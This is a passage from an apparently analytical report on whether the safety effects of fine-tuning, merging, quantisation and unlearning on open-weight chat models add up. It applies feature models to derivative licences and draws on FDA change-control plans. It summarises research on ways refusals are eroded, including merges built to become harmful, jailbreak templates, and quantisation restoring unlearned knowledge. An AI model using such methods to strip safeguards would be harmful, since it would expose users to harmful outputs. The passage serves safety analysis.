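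In the earlier invented example, quantisation alone raised the rate from 2% to 4% and fine-tuning alone raised it from 2% to 5%, so a is 2, b is 3 and the forecast is 7%. If a test of the combined model found 30%, the interaction would be 23 percentage points. A company that had listed both modifications because neither took the rate above 5% would have permitted a model that answers 30% of harmful requests.

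If two modifications each raised the rate from 2% to 60%, adding their effects would forecast 118%. The measured rate can't exceed 100%, so the interaction would have to be negative. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale, as in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tested two ways of protecting Llama-3-8B-Instruct while fine-tuning it on three harmless tasks. With no protection, the harmful-response rate ended at 38.3% on average. Mixing examples of good responses into the training data lowered it to 1.2%, and training the model to keep its original output probabilities on those examples lowered it to 4.9%. Adding the two reductions gives a forecast of −32.2%. The measured rate with both was 1.4%, so the interaction is +33.6 points, even though the combination worked almost as well as the better method alone. Ruellan and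 Benavides-Prado say that such figures reflect the scale of measurement and don't identify a mechanism inside the model.

The choice of scale can also create or hide an interaction. In the invented example, quantisation doubles the rate and fine-tuning multiplies it by 2.5, so the multiplicative forecast is 2% × 2 × 2.5 = 10%, while the additive forecast is 7%. A measured rate of 10% would be an interaction of 3 points on the additive scale and none on the multiplicative one. A measured rate of 7% would be an interaction only on the multiplicative scale. Multiplying the odds (answers divided by refusals) instead of the rates keeps the forecast below 100%, and here it gives 9.7%. A measured rate of 30% is far above all three forecasts, but an interaction of 2 or 3 points may depend entirely on the scale. Percentage points are still the natural unit for a licence, because the company cares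 how many harmful requests the model answers.

### Why adding weights can add skills

Merging looks like the best case for addition, because it adds the weights themselves. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original weights. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, write the simplest kind of merge like this:

```
task vector   =  fine-tuned weights − original weights
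merged model  =  original weights + λ1 × (task vector 1) + λ2 × (task vector 2)
```

The numbers λ1 and λ2 set the strength of each change. If a weight is 0.50 in the released model, 0.53 after training on maths and 0.49 after training on code, the task vectors' entries for that weight are +0.03 and −0.01. Adding both at full strength gives 0.52.

This often produces a model with both skills. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that models fine-tuned from the same starting weights tend to stay in one region where the training error is low, so weights between those of two such models usually give a working model too. According to the survey, the error of the average of two models exceeds the mean of their separate errors by at most (L/8) × d², where d is the distance between their weights and L limits how sharply the error can curve.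 Halving the distance cuts this bound to a quarter. However, the bound applies to the error on a task, not to the harmful-response rate.

According to Song and Zheng, skills survive a merge when the fine-tunes changed the weights in ways that don't overlap, and all the skills get worse when the changes conflict. They add that no complete theory predicts which abilities a merged model will keep. Positive interactions can also be beneficial, as when a merged model gains an ability. One project used an automated search to find the best proportions for merging a Japanese language model with a maths model. The merged model could solve maths problems in Japanese, which neither parent could do well.

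Adding the weight changes from two fine-tunes doesn't add their effects on behaviour, because a network passes numbers through many layers that multiply them. Take a toy network that multiplies its input by 1 and then by 1 again, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1. One fine-tune changes the first multiplier to 3, which raises the output by 2. Another changes the second multiplier to 4, which raises the output by 3. Adding these effects predicts an output of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 when both changes are made. The actual output is 3 × 4 = 12, even though the weight changes add exactly, because the combination contributes an extra 2 × 3 that neither change produces alone.

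Refusal also works somewhat like a switch. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model refuses a request whenever an internal score is above 5, and that two modifications each lower the score by 3. A request that starts at 9 falls to 6 with either modification, and the model still refuses it. With both, it falls to 3 and the model answers. A request that starts at 7 falls to 4 with either modification, so the model already answers it and the second modification adds nothing. The two modifications therefore have a positive interaction on requests the model firmly refuses and a negative one on requests it only just refuses.

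### What happens when people merge models

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tested how behaviour changes with the strength of a single task vector. They moved the weights of the chat versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B back towards those of the raw models, a tenth of the way at a time. The table gives a score on a toxicity test, where higher is safer, and the share of correct answers on a test of hazardous knowledge, where lower is safer.

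| Share of the chat tuning kept | Gemma, toxicity test | Gemma, hazardous knowledge | Qwen, toxicity test | Qwen, hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (chat model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0% (raw model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Removing a tenth of the tuning lowered Gemma's toxicity score from 86.4 to 58.2, about two thirds of the way to the raw model's score. If behaviour changed in proportion to the weights, Gemma would have lost only a tenth of the tuning's benefit and scored 82.1. The same change hardly affected the hazardous-knowledge scores, presumably because the raw models already had the knowledge.

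Hu and colleagues argue that a merge of this kind can't be less safe than the raw model, which anyone can download anyway. Their figures don't quite support that, since all nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the raw Qwen model on the toxicity test, though the differences are small and may be noise. Hu and colleagues also tried strengthening the tuning that had taught the model to follow instructions, instead of weakening it. With the tuning at 1.1 times its normal strength, the model followed 75.4% of the instructions in a standard test. At twice the normal strength, which is the same as adding the task vector a second time, it followed only 10.3%.

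Two different task vectors can also interfere when they seem unrelated. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade how harmful a medical request is and another to refuse harmful requests. The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so there was little direct conflict between them. The first copy graded 77.0% of requests correctly, but no merged model graded more than 12.9% correctly, which is worse than guessing among the four grades. Merging reduced refusal much less, from 88.0% of harmful requests in the second copy to between 81% and 85% in the merged models.

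The refusal task vector was four to five times as long, which Choudhary and colleagues think is the main reason it dominated. It came from far more training data, so they repeated the experiment with equal amounts. Models merged with three of the four methods still graded no more than 10.5% of requests correctly. The fourth method raised this to 20.0%, but the refusal rate fell to 29.2%. These merges averaged the two models, which halves each task vector, so they are not a strict test of the formula r0 + a + b. But halving both vectors doesn't explain why one skill survived and the other didn't. An average over the two skills would hide this kind of loss, and *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) recommends reporting the worst result as well, partly because merging can dilute safety adapters.

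The effect of a task vector also depends on the model that receives it. Ma and colleagues built 120 merged models from three chat models, two skills, four merging methods and five strengths. Adding a maths skill lowered the harmful-response rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 20% to as low as 9%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 17% to as low as 7%. On Mistral-7B, which started at 48%, the same kind of merge raised the rate to at least 51%. The choice of merging method hardly mattered, as the results of all four were within 3.5 points of each other. Ma and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in Qwen and Llama to an error in how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text, but the skill still did little harm to those two models and clearly harmed Mistral. A company therefore can't measure a on one model and use it in a forecast for another.

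Ma and colleagues hoped to predict the damage from the weights alone, by measuring how much a task vector overlaps with the directions associated with refusal. The measure reliably detected only one way of removing refusals. The maths vectors and the vector from a model trained not to refuse all had an overlap of about 0.001, where 1 would be complete overlap, yet merging the vector from that model into Qwen raised the harmful-response rate from 20% to 47%.

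A forecast based on plain harmful requests can miss risk altogether. A maths merge of Gemma-2-9B answered only 2% of such requests, but 60% when Ma and colleagues put them into publicly known jailbreak templates. The original Gemma answered 64% with the same templates, so the merge did not create this risk, and r0 measured on plain requests was already misleading.

### One fine-tune after another

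The best evidence on sequences comes from the main experiment by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA adapters on three harmless tasks: writing code, summarising news in German and answering science questions. They used all six orders and tested the model on 240 harmful requests after every step. The released model had a harmful-response rate of 5.8%. As the first task, code raised it to 30.4%, summaries to 28.7% and science to 10.4%. These four rates give an additive forecast for each pair of tasks.

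| Fine-tunes, in order | Additive forecast | Measured | Interaction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, then summaries | 53.3% | 30.4% | −23 |
| Summaries, then code | 53.3% | 30.4% | −23 |
| Code, then science | 35.0% | 34.6% | 0 |
| Science, then code | 35.0% | 22.1% | −13 |
| Summaries, then science | 33.3% | 38.8% | +5 |
| Science, then summaries | 33.3% | 22.1% | −11 |

For all three tasks together, the forecast is 57.9%, and the measured rates ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, depending on the order of fine-tuning. Combining odds instead of percentage points would raise the forecast to 84%, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the shortfall. A more likely explanation is that fine-tuning on code and on summaries removed the same refusals, so whichever came second had fewer left to remove.

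The combined effect of code and science was almost exactly additive in one order and 13 points below the forecast in the other. Science looked like the safest task when it came first, adding fewer than 5 points. When it came after the other two, it added 13 points in one sequence and 22 in the other. The invented licence would treat different orders of the same datasets as one configuration, because it records only which datasets a licensee used.

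Adding task vectors gives the same result in either order, since a + b equals b + a. Order can matter when a model is fine-tuned in sequence, because the second round of training starts from weights that the first has changed and so produces a different task vector. A test of a science adapter on the released model is therefore weak evidence about a science adapter trained on top of a code model.

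Small interactions in the table may be noise. An interaction combines four measured rates, each with its own error, and with 240 requests the combined sampling error is about 5 points. That makes the +5 indistinguishable from zero, but not the −23. Results also vary between training runs. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one sequence with three random seeds, the final rate varied by about 2.5 points. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that researchers usually run each fine-tune only once, because of the cost, and that different AI judges may label the same answer differently.

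The order effect appears in more than one model. Mistral-7B started at 52.1% and finished between 57.9% and 76.2% depending on the order, against an additive forecast of 88.8%. Gemma-2-9B started at 2.1% and finished between 5.8% and 15.4%. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same four datasets in two orders and found rates of 7.8% and 15.5%. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) found that safety suffered more when training on an ordinary task came after safety training than when it came before.

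Order matters much less when each step does little damage. *Continual Safety Alignment* proposes a method that selects training examples by how strongly they would change the model. This method gave rates of 1.0% and 0.8% in the two orders. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used both of their protections on Llama, the final rate was between 0.8% and 2.1% in all six orders, but the model refused 10.4% of harmless requests on one test instead of 4.8%.

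### Fine-tuning followed by quantisation

The hospital plans to train an adapter and then quantise the result to 4 bits. To measure how the two changes interact, somebody would have to test four models: the released one, a fine-tuned one, a quantised one, and one with both changes. Published experiments that report all four are hard to find.

Even quantisation alone has inconsistent effects on safety. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites six audits of quantised chat models and notes that quantisation improved safety in some cases and worsened it in others, depending on the model and method. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same split among reasoning models. Most ways of compressing two distilled models made them less harmful, but quantising QwQ-32B made it more harmful. So b in the formula can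 be positive or negative even without fine-tuning.

One example of an interaction involves "unlearning", which is extra training that tries to remove specific knowledge from a model. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding that quantisation can bring back up to 83% of the sensitive information that unlearning had removed. Rounding gives an intuitive reason. Suppose quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.53. Both values round to 0.5, so quantisation erases the change. Testing the two modifications separately could miss this effect, because unlearning would look protective and quantisation might look harmless.

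Rounding could equally erase the damage from a light fine-tune, so the interaction might favour the hospital. A developer can also design quantisation to restore safety that fine-tuning has weakened. *Q-realign* (2026) does this in under 40 minutes on a single consumer graphics card for a model with 7 billion weights. Ordinary quantisation can't be relied on to do the same. *Q-resafe* (2025) tested quantised versions of models fine-tuned on as few as ten examples, and concluded that fine-tuning could still compromise safety however well the original developer had aligned the model.

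### Adapters designed to be added

If the effects of separate modifications don't add, developers can try to make them add. In *PALETTE*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) built adapters that providers can use to let authorised professionals ask about one normally restricted domain. A provider with many domains can't train a separate adapter for every combination of permissions, so each adapter has to work alongside the others. Tan and colleagues trained each adapter to have almost no effect outside its own domain, then combined adapters by adding their weights, with no further training.

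The adapters mostly kept their separate effects. On Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers tested five pairs of adapters drawn from five domains. In the domains a pair was meant to change, the refusal rate fell from nearly 100% to between 6% and 22%. The average score on two standard tests of general ability stayed within about 1 point of the original 78.3%.

Each pair had a small effect outside those domains. Average refusal in the three domains that the pair was not meant to affect fell from nearly 100% to 82%, and the lowest figure was 68.5%. The average fell less in the larger Qwen2.5-14B, from 96% to 90%. Part of this may be leakage from the individual adapters rather than an interaction between them. Tan and colleagues warn that closely related domains may conflict and need extra work to reconcile.

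This is good evidence that a developer who controls all the adapters can make their effects roughly add up. It is weaker evidence about adapters from a public website, whose makers trained them separately and never tried to confine their effects.

### When addition is good enough

For harmless fine-tunes of the same released model, the additive forecast is more useful as a rough ceiling than as a prediction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested twelve sequences of three fine-tunes on Llama and Mistral, and every one finished below its forecast. After two steps, only two of the twelve were above it, by about 5 and 2.5 points. A cautious company could add up the separate increases, allow a margin of perhaps 10 points, and list the combinations that stay under its limit. This approach would forbid some safe models, because the forecast was often 20 or 30 points too high, and the company would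 need to check the ceiling again for larger models and other kinds of data.

Adding the risks of separate changes is a reasonable way to predict their combined risk when each change is small, each affects a different kind of request, and its developer has measured it on the same model and in the same order as the licensee will apply it. Palette comes close to meeting these conditions, but its worst result was still about 30 points off the prediction.

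Neither use is safe when one step can undo another, as quantisation can undo unlearning, or when the licensee merges in a stranger's model. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that someone can build models that seem safe individually but answer up to 85.4% of harmful requests once merged. The company would have to test the combined model in these cases or keep the combination off the list.

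## What can variability modelling express about fine-tuning risk, and what can it not?

A feature model can exclude a dangerous combination of modifications even when it permits each one separately. It specifies which combinations are valid and requires no assumption about how they behave, so the finding that risks are rarely additive is not an objection to feature models as such. People assume additivity when they test two modifications separately, find both acceptable, and conclude that the pair must be acceptable too. They could make the same mistake in a licence written entirely in prose.

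A propositional formula can pick out any set of configurations. The invented licence permits twelve derivatives, and if the company found that only seven were safe, it could write a formula that permitted exactly those seven. Finding out which seven are safe is the hard part. It is also unclear whether two models that fit the same description are similar enough for one rule to cover both.

### Lessons from telephone networks

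Telephone companies began offering optional features in the 1960s, when computers took control of their switches. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues explain in *Feature interaction* (2002) that developers usually built and tested each feature in isolation. They give the example of a customer with both call waiting and call forwarding who is on the phone when a second call arrives. The network can either announce the call or forward it, and either choice makes the other feature fail.

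One feature can also defeat a protection that another provides. In an example from Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999), Bob writes to Alice through an email service that hides his address. He then goes on holiday and turns on automatic replies. His mail system answers Alice from his real address, so she learns who he is. Both features worked as designed, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem. Zave stresses that other interactions are useful. A licence should encourage useful interactions, such as an adapter repairing the damage from fine-tuning.

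Calder and colleagues report that many researchers favour filtering, where a quick check discards the combinations unlikely to interact and engineers analyse the rest in detail. Filtering is easier when each feature has a written specification, because engineers can look for two features that respond to the same event. A fine-tuned model has no such specification, and Ma and colleagues had little success in predicting harmful merges from the weights.

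### Known bad pairs and numerical limits

When someone discovers a bad pair, they can record it in one line. The Universal Variability Language (UVL) has become the de facto standard for writing feature models, according to *Capturing and Exploiting Design Pattern Variability in Mobile Application Generation* (2026). *UVL* (Benavides, Sundermann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online shop that can't offer bank transfers in its mobile app, which is written `!("Bank Transfer" & "Mobile App")`, where `!` means "not". The company could write the same kind of rule for unlearning and quantisation, since quantisation can bring back what unlearning removed. If three modifications were dangerous only when all three were combined, the rule would name all three and still allow any two of them.

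UVL can also attach numbers, called attributes, to features. In the shop, high security costs 100 and standard security 50, and the rule `sum(Price) < 200` limits the total. *Pseudo-Boolean d-DNNF Compilation for Expressive Feature Modeling Constructs* (2025) defines such sums so that an attribute counts at its full value if its feature is selected and as zero if not. This is right for prices, but if the company replaces prices with increases in the harmful-response rate, the rule assumes that the increases from different features can be added together.

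The company can correct the sum if it knows the interaction. In the invented example from the start, quantisation adds 2 points to the original 2%, fine-tuning adds 3, and the interaction adds another 8. Those 8 points can have their own entry:

```
features
    Derivative
        optional
            Quantised   {Added 2}
            Adapter     {Added 3}
            Together    {Added 8}

constraints
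    Together <=> (Quantised & Adapter)
    sum(Added) <= 5
```

The symbol `<=>` makes "Together" true exactly when both of the other features are true. A model with both changes then has a sum of 13, so the licence forbids it. Without the entry for "Together", the sum would be 5, and the licence would permit a model that answers 15% of harmful requests.

UVL also supports numeric features, so a licence could limit the number of training examples or the size of an adapter. Rules with arithmetic need a different kind of solver from yes-or-no rules, but that hardly matters for a list of a few dozen features.

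### Predicting a property from the features

Engineers use a similar sum to predict how fast a program will run. Siegmund, Grebhahn and colleagues, in *Performance-Influence Models for Highly Configurable Systems*, define a performance-influence model as a formula of this form:

```
predicted value  =  base value
                    + sum of the effects of single options
                    + sum of the effects of interactions
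```

They illustrate it with an invented database, whose running time in seconds is:

```
50 + 20·E + 15·C + 5·S − 0.5·P + 1.5·D²
   − 10·E·C + 0.3·E·P + 2.5·E·C·D
```

E, C and S are 1 if the user turns on encryption, compression or statistics, and 0 otherwise. P and D are the page size and database size, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With P and D at 0, encryption alone raises the time from 50 seconds to 70, and compression alone raises it to 65. With both on, the formula gives 75 seconds rather than the additive forecast of 85, because compressed data are quicker to encrypt. The last term makes this saving smaller for large databases. In the same notation, the harmful-response rate of the invented chat model is 2 + 2·Q + 3·A + 8·Q·A, where Q stands for quantisation and A for the adapter.

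Siegmund and colleagues find such a formula for a real program by measuring a sample of its configurations and adding terms one at a time. At each step, their software adds whichever term most improves the predictions, and it stops when further terms hardly help. It tries single options first, then interactions that involve options already in the formula. They tested the method on six systems with up to 10^31 configurations, including a video encoder and Java's garbage collector. The best formula for each system had a mean error below 19%. Most formulas needed only a few dozen terms, because few of the possible interactions had much effect.

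Some of those few were large. Their formula for the database Berkeley DB has no term for encryption alone but a very large one for encryption combined with a certain type of index. In a simulation based on the same database, formulas learned by testing options one at a time had a mean error of 61%, and testing pairs reduced this to 6%.

A formula like this could describe harmful-response rates, including the interactions that the additive forecast misses. Siegmund and colleagues warn that the method needs repeatable behaviour, because nobody can learn the effect of an option if two identical runs give very different results. Fine-tuning is probably repeatable enough for large effects, since repeated runs of one sequence on Llama gave similar results. Siegmund and colleagues also expect software defects to be much harder to predict than speed, because a defect is a more isolated event. The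 average rate over hundreds of harmful requests is comparable to speed. A formula fitted to such averages would not reveal a backdoor that responds to one secret phrase, which is more like a defect.

### What it costs to test combinations

The number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of optional modifications.

| Combinations to test | 10 modifications | 20 modifications |
|---|---|---|
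| One at a time | 10 | 20 |
| Every pair | 45 | 190 |
| Every triple | 120 | 1,140 |
| Every subset, including none | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

If one machine needed an hour to train and test each model, 20 modifications would take about 8 days for the pairs, nearly 7 weeks for the triples and about 120 years for every subset. *On the Relation of External and Internal Feature Interactions* (2017) measured every configuration of the program it studied, to identify the program's interactions as precisely as possible, but this is practical only for a small family.

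Engineers usually save effort by choosing tests that each cover many pairs. With three options A, B and C, four tests are enough: no options on, A with B, A with C, and B with C. Every pair then occurs in all four states (both on, both off, and each on without the other). For 20 options, eight well-chosen tests do the same.

This is a good way to find out whether a program crashes, but it suits fine-tuning less well. Those eight tests would combine an average of about ten modifications each. If one of the resulting models answered 30% of harmful requests, the cause could be any of 45 pairs or a larger group. One modification could also hide the effect of another, as the first fine-tune in a sequence often does.

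Siegmund and colleagues avoid this by testing each pair with as few other options as possible, which takes many more tests. A compiler with 53 yes-or-no options would have needed 2,809 measurements. They found that only 10 options had a relevant effect in the first round, which tests options separately, and that restricting the pair tests to those would reduce the number to 100. That shortcut makes sense when measuring speed, but it would be dangerous when testing for safety. If two models seemed safe individually and became harmful only once merged, a company using the shortcut would exclude both from the pair tests and miss the harm.

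### Where the method works on language models

*Pimp My LLM* applied feature models, pair coverage and prediction to the settings that control how a language model generates text. One setting, the temperature, determines how random each word choice is, and another determines where the computer stores intermediate results. The feature model has 96 features and about 9.37 trillion valid configurations, of which the researchers tested 254. Two samples, of 77 and 81 configurations, each covered the pairs of features, and the other 96 configurations were chosen at random.

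The researchers ran every configuration ten times on three small models that write code, using 164 Python problems, for a total of 7,620 runs and about 1.25 million prompts. They measured energy use, response time and the share of problems solved, then trained a random forest on 80% of the results. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. On the remaining configurations, its predictions accounted for 95% of the variation in energy use, 94% in response time and 99% in the share of problems solved.

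Predictions like these help a user choose a configuration. The 7-billion-weight model solved 75% of the problems using about 23 kilojoules with a simple configuration, and 80% using about 64 kilojoules with an elaborate one.

But covering every pair did not guarantee good predictions. The forest accounted for 94% of the variation in energy when trained on one of the two pair-covering samples alone, 74% when trained on the other alone, and 91% when trained on the random sample.

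These settings suit the method much better than training data does. A temperature of 0.7 is the same for every licensee, but "own screened data" could
 mean different data for each of them. Changing the temperature doesn't alter the weights, so the researchers could reset the settings and measure again without training a new model. All the settings apply at once, so their order doesn't matter. But about 3% of the generated configurations failed to run because the feature model lacked some necessary rules. The predictions also covered only the same three models and the same set of problems, and *Pimp My LLM* notes that other tasks and models may behave differently.

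### Facts the company can express and already knows

The company can state some facts about risk in a feature model today. It can exclude quantisation after unlearning, forbid training on data generated by another derivative of the same release, or require a repair adapter after fine-tuning. It can permit one particular file of examples with a fixed number of steps and a fixed learning rate. In each case somebody has already done the experiment, and the rule needs only clear definitions.

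However, such facts go out of date. If somebody invents a form of quantisation that preserves unlearning, the rule will forbid a good combination until the company splits "quantisation" into two features. UVL features can have text attributes, so the company could use these to record which experiment led to each restriction. Later drafters would then know when to reconsider it.

### Facts it could express but can't afford to establish

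A feature model could record the test result for every combination of 20 optional modifications, but nobody will run the 1,048,576 tests required. The best solution is to permit fewer combinations. In UVL, the group cardinality `[0..2]` allows at most two features from a group. With that limit, 20 modifications give 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 configurations, which the company could test in about nine days at an hour each.

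In *Exploiting the Enumeration of All Feature Model Configurations*, Galindo, Acher and colleagues recommend listing every valid configuration where possible, partly because engineers can then build and test each product. They acknowledge that this is impossible for very large product families. It would be easy for a licence that permits at most two modifications.

The limit would inconvenience people who want to fine-tune, merge and quantise a model, which is a common sequence. The company would also have to measure again whenever it updated the released model or changed its set of harmful test requests. *White-Box Analysis over Machine Learning* (2021) notes that a performance-influence model describes a system under a given workload and in a given environment, and here the workload is that set of requests.

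### Order and repetition

A configuration is a set of features, so it doesn't record the order of the steps or how many times each one was repeated. With five types of modification and chains of up to three steps, there are 25 possible sets (5 with one type, 10 with two and 10 with three) but 155 possible sequences (5 + 25 + 125). The set "fine-tuning and merging" covers eight of these sequences, including fine-tuning before merging, merging before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning both before and after a merge.

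UVL can record repetition with a feature cardinality, which lets a user select the same feature more than once. This distinguishes one round of fine-tuning from two and raises the number of distinguishable derivatives from 25 to 55, but it still doesn't record the order of the modifications.

Diskin, Safilian and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Product Lines with Kripke Structures and Modal Logic*, propose modelling a product as being built one feature at a time. Their model of a car can require anyone who has added an engine to choose between petrol and electric before starting on the gears. A licence could similarly require safety training to come after all other fine-tuning. However, the model does not fit a series of fine-tunes, because in it each step adds one feature, and adding the same features in a different order gives the same product.

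An ordinary feature model can do better if the company sets a maximum number of steps:

```
Derivative
├── Step 1 (mandatory), exactly one of the five types
├── Step 2 (optional), exactly one of the five types
└── Step 3 (optional), exactly one of the five types

Rule:  Step 3 requires Step 2
```

Each type becomes a separate feature at each step, so the tree can represent order, but the company would have exactly 155 valid configurations to test instead of 25. With 20 types of modification, it would have 8,420. A merge complicates this further, because each of the merged models has its own chain.

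### The starting model

The same modification can be harmless on one released model and harmful on another. The obvious fix is to write a separate feature model for each release, with its own measurements. Reusing the company's old results for a new release is risky even if the two releases behave alike. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) varied the text used at the very end of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Including safety text at that point didn't make the model refuse more after it had been trained to follow instructions. But when the versions with and without safety text then went through the same further training, the one with safety text kept far more of its refusals.

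The effect appeared only when the safety text came last, and it weakened when that text was a smaller share of pretraining. The model that kept more refusals also refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Still, two models can look alike in tests and respond differently to the same fine-tuning. The paper recommends that developers report what a model was trained on last. The company can do that for its own releases, but it may never learn this about someone else's model that a licensee wants to merge.

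### What the data teaches

The feature "own screened data" covers an unlimited number of datasets, and the effect of each depends on what the model learns from it. The company could replace this single feature with several more detailed ones that describe the data's topic, size, source and language. *Variability-Aware Machine Learning Model Selection* (Tavares, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses a feature model to choose a machine-learning method, with features for the size of the dataset, the type of data and what the user wants to predict.

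Two datasets can match on all of these and still differ in risk, as the experiments on insecure code showed. The company could add a feature for the stated purpose of the requests, and another for alarming words scattered through harmless instructions, but only after somebody had found each problem.

A theory of why fine-tuning weakens refusals might suggest better features in advance. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite an explanation that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer, where later training can easily change its effect. If that is the whole explanation, the company should add a feature for how the training answers begin. The results of *Safety Offset Learning* suggest this wouldn't be enough, because rewriting only the instructions made the data much more damaging even though the answers began exactly as before.

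At the extreme, each training example could be a feature. The description would then be complete but useless as a list, because the number of ways to choose 1,000 examples from 10,000 has more than 1,400 digits, and the examples wouldn't include the hospital's notes.

A more promising fix is to replace the description with a measurement, such as the risk score that Wang, Zhang and colleagues calculate for each example. An average score could be a numeric feature with an upper limit, and the hospital could calculate it without showing anyone its notes. The feature model would then only compare a number with a limit. But the score sometimes ranks groups of examples in the wrong order, so a low score doesn't guarantee a safe model. To let licensees calculate it, the company would also have to publish the direction in which harmful training moves the weights, which would help anyone trying to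 remove the refusals.

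## Does adding a test of the finished model make the list work?

Testing the finished model would close many of the gaps that a description leaves. If somebody measures the result before anyone uses it, the company doesn't need to know in advance what a model will learn from a dataset, how two modifications interact or which came first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulates some medical software with a list of permitted changes and a test for each. An open-weight licence could use the same approach, but the licensee who runs the test has an interest in passing it, and current safety tests can make fine-tuned models look safer or more dangerous than they are.

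### The FDA's list of future changes

A manufacturer of software that reads medical scans may want to retrain it regularly, but each significant change would normally need a new application to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe future changes in its original application and then make them without applying again. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA reissued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The guidance recommends the same three parts for a plan as the December 2024 version, which explains them as follows.

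The first part describes each planned change. In a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials advised manufacturers to include only a few specific changes they can test, and to keep those changes within the device's intended use.

The second part is a protocol for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing the device, with acceptance criteria set in advance. The manufacturer keeps the test data away from the people and programs that train the model, and compares the modified device with both the original and the latest version. If a change fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

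The third part is an impact assessment. It compares the unmodified device with a version containing each change, and discusses the benefits and risks. The manufacturer must also discuss how the changes affect one another and describe their cumulative effect. The FDA wants evidence that the combination is unlikely to add unaddressed risks, so showing that each change is safe separately isn't enough. The protocol should also provide for testing the whole device after each change and after all of them together.

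One of the FDA's examples is an imaging system sold with a drug that makes possible cancers easier to see. The software highlights suspicious areas, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to work faster. The plan allows this if sensitivity (the share of real lesions it finds) and specificity (the share of harmless areas it leaves unmarked) stay above a set level. The retrained software is 20% faster and statistically as accurate as the original, so the manufacturer can release it. The FDA doesn't give a figure for the set level, but if it were 90%, a version with a sensitivity of 88% would fail even if it were twice as fast.

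The manufacturer then wants to use the system with a different dose of the drug. The plan doesn't mention doses, and the change could significantly affect safety, so the manufacturer has to apply again even if the test results are good.

Two other examples are useful for a licence. In one, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to judge it against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. Although the change is on the list, the manufacturer needs a new application because it hasn't followed the agreed test. In the other, retraining leaves a patient monitor's accuracy unchanged but also enables it to predict that a patient will become unstable, which nobody planned. The manufacturer can't advertise that ability under the plan, because the protocol contains no test for it.

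### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans so far. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. This low share doesn't mean that the method fails, because plans are optional and the FDA authorised the first of the 43 devices only in the third quarter of 2023. Use is growing in radiology, where *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 34 devices with plans up to April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025.

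Dabek and colleagues found that the public documents mentioned an impact assessment, the part that matters most for combinations, for only 72% of the plans. The other manufacturers may still have done one, since the FDA sees more than the public does. But there is little public information about how manufacturers assess interactions.

At least one manufacturer has completed the whole process, for Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that an update under Fibresolve's plan had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original device. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test set.

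### What European law counts as a new product

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices. A system needs a new conformity assessment, the check it must pass before sale, if it undergoes a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and covered them in the first assessment. Recital 128 gives the reasoning but doesn't mention a test after each change. The Act also doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) treats the FDA's plan as the closest point of reference.

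*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, gives an example of what a good plan can still miss. A hospital uses one vendor's software to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another's to raise an alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second program uses the first program's estimate to set its alarm threshold. The first vendor releases an update, covered by its plan, that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm program was validated on the old estimates, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

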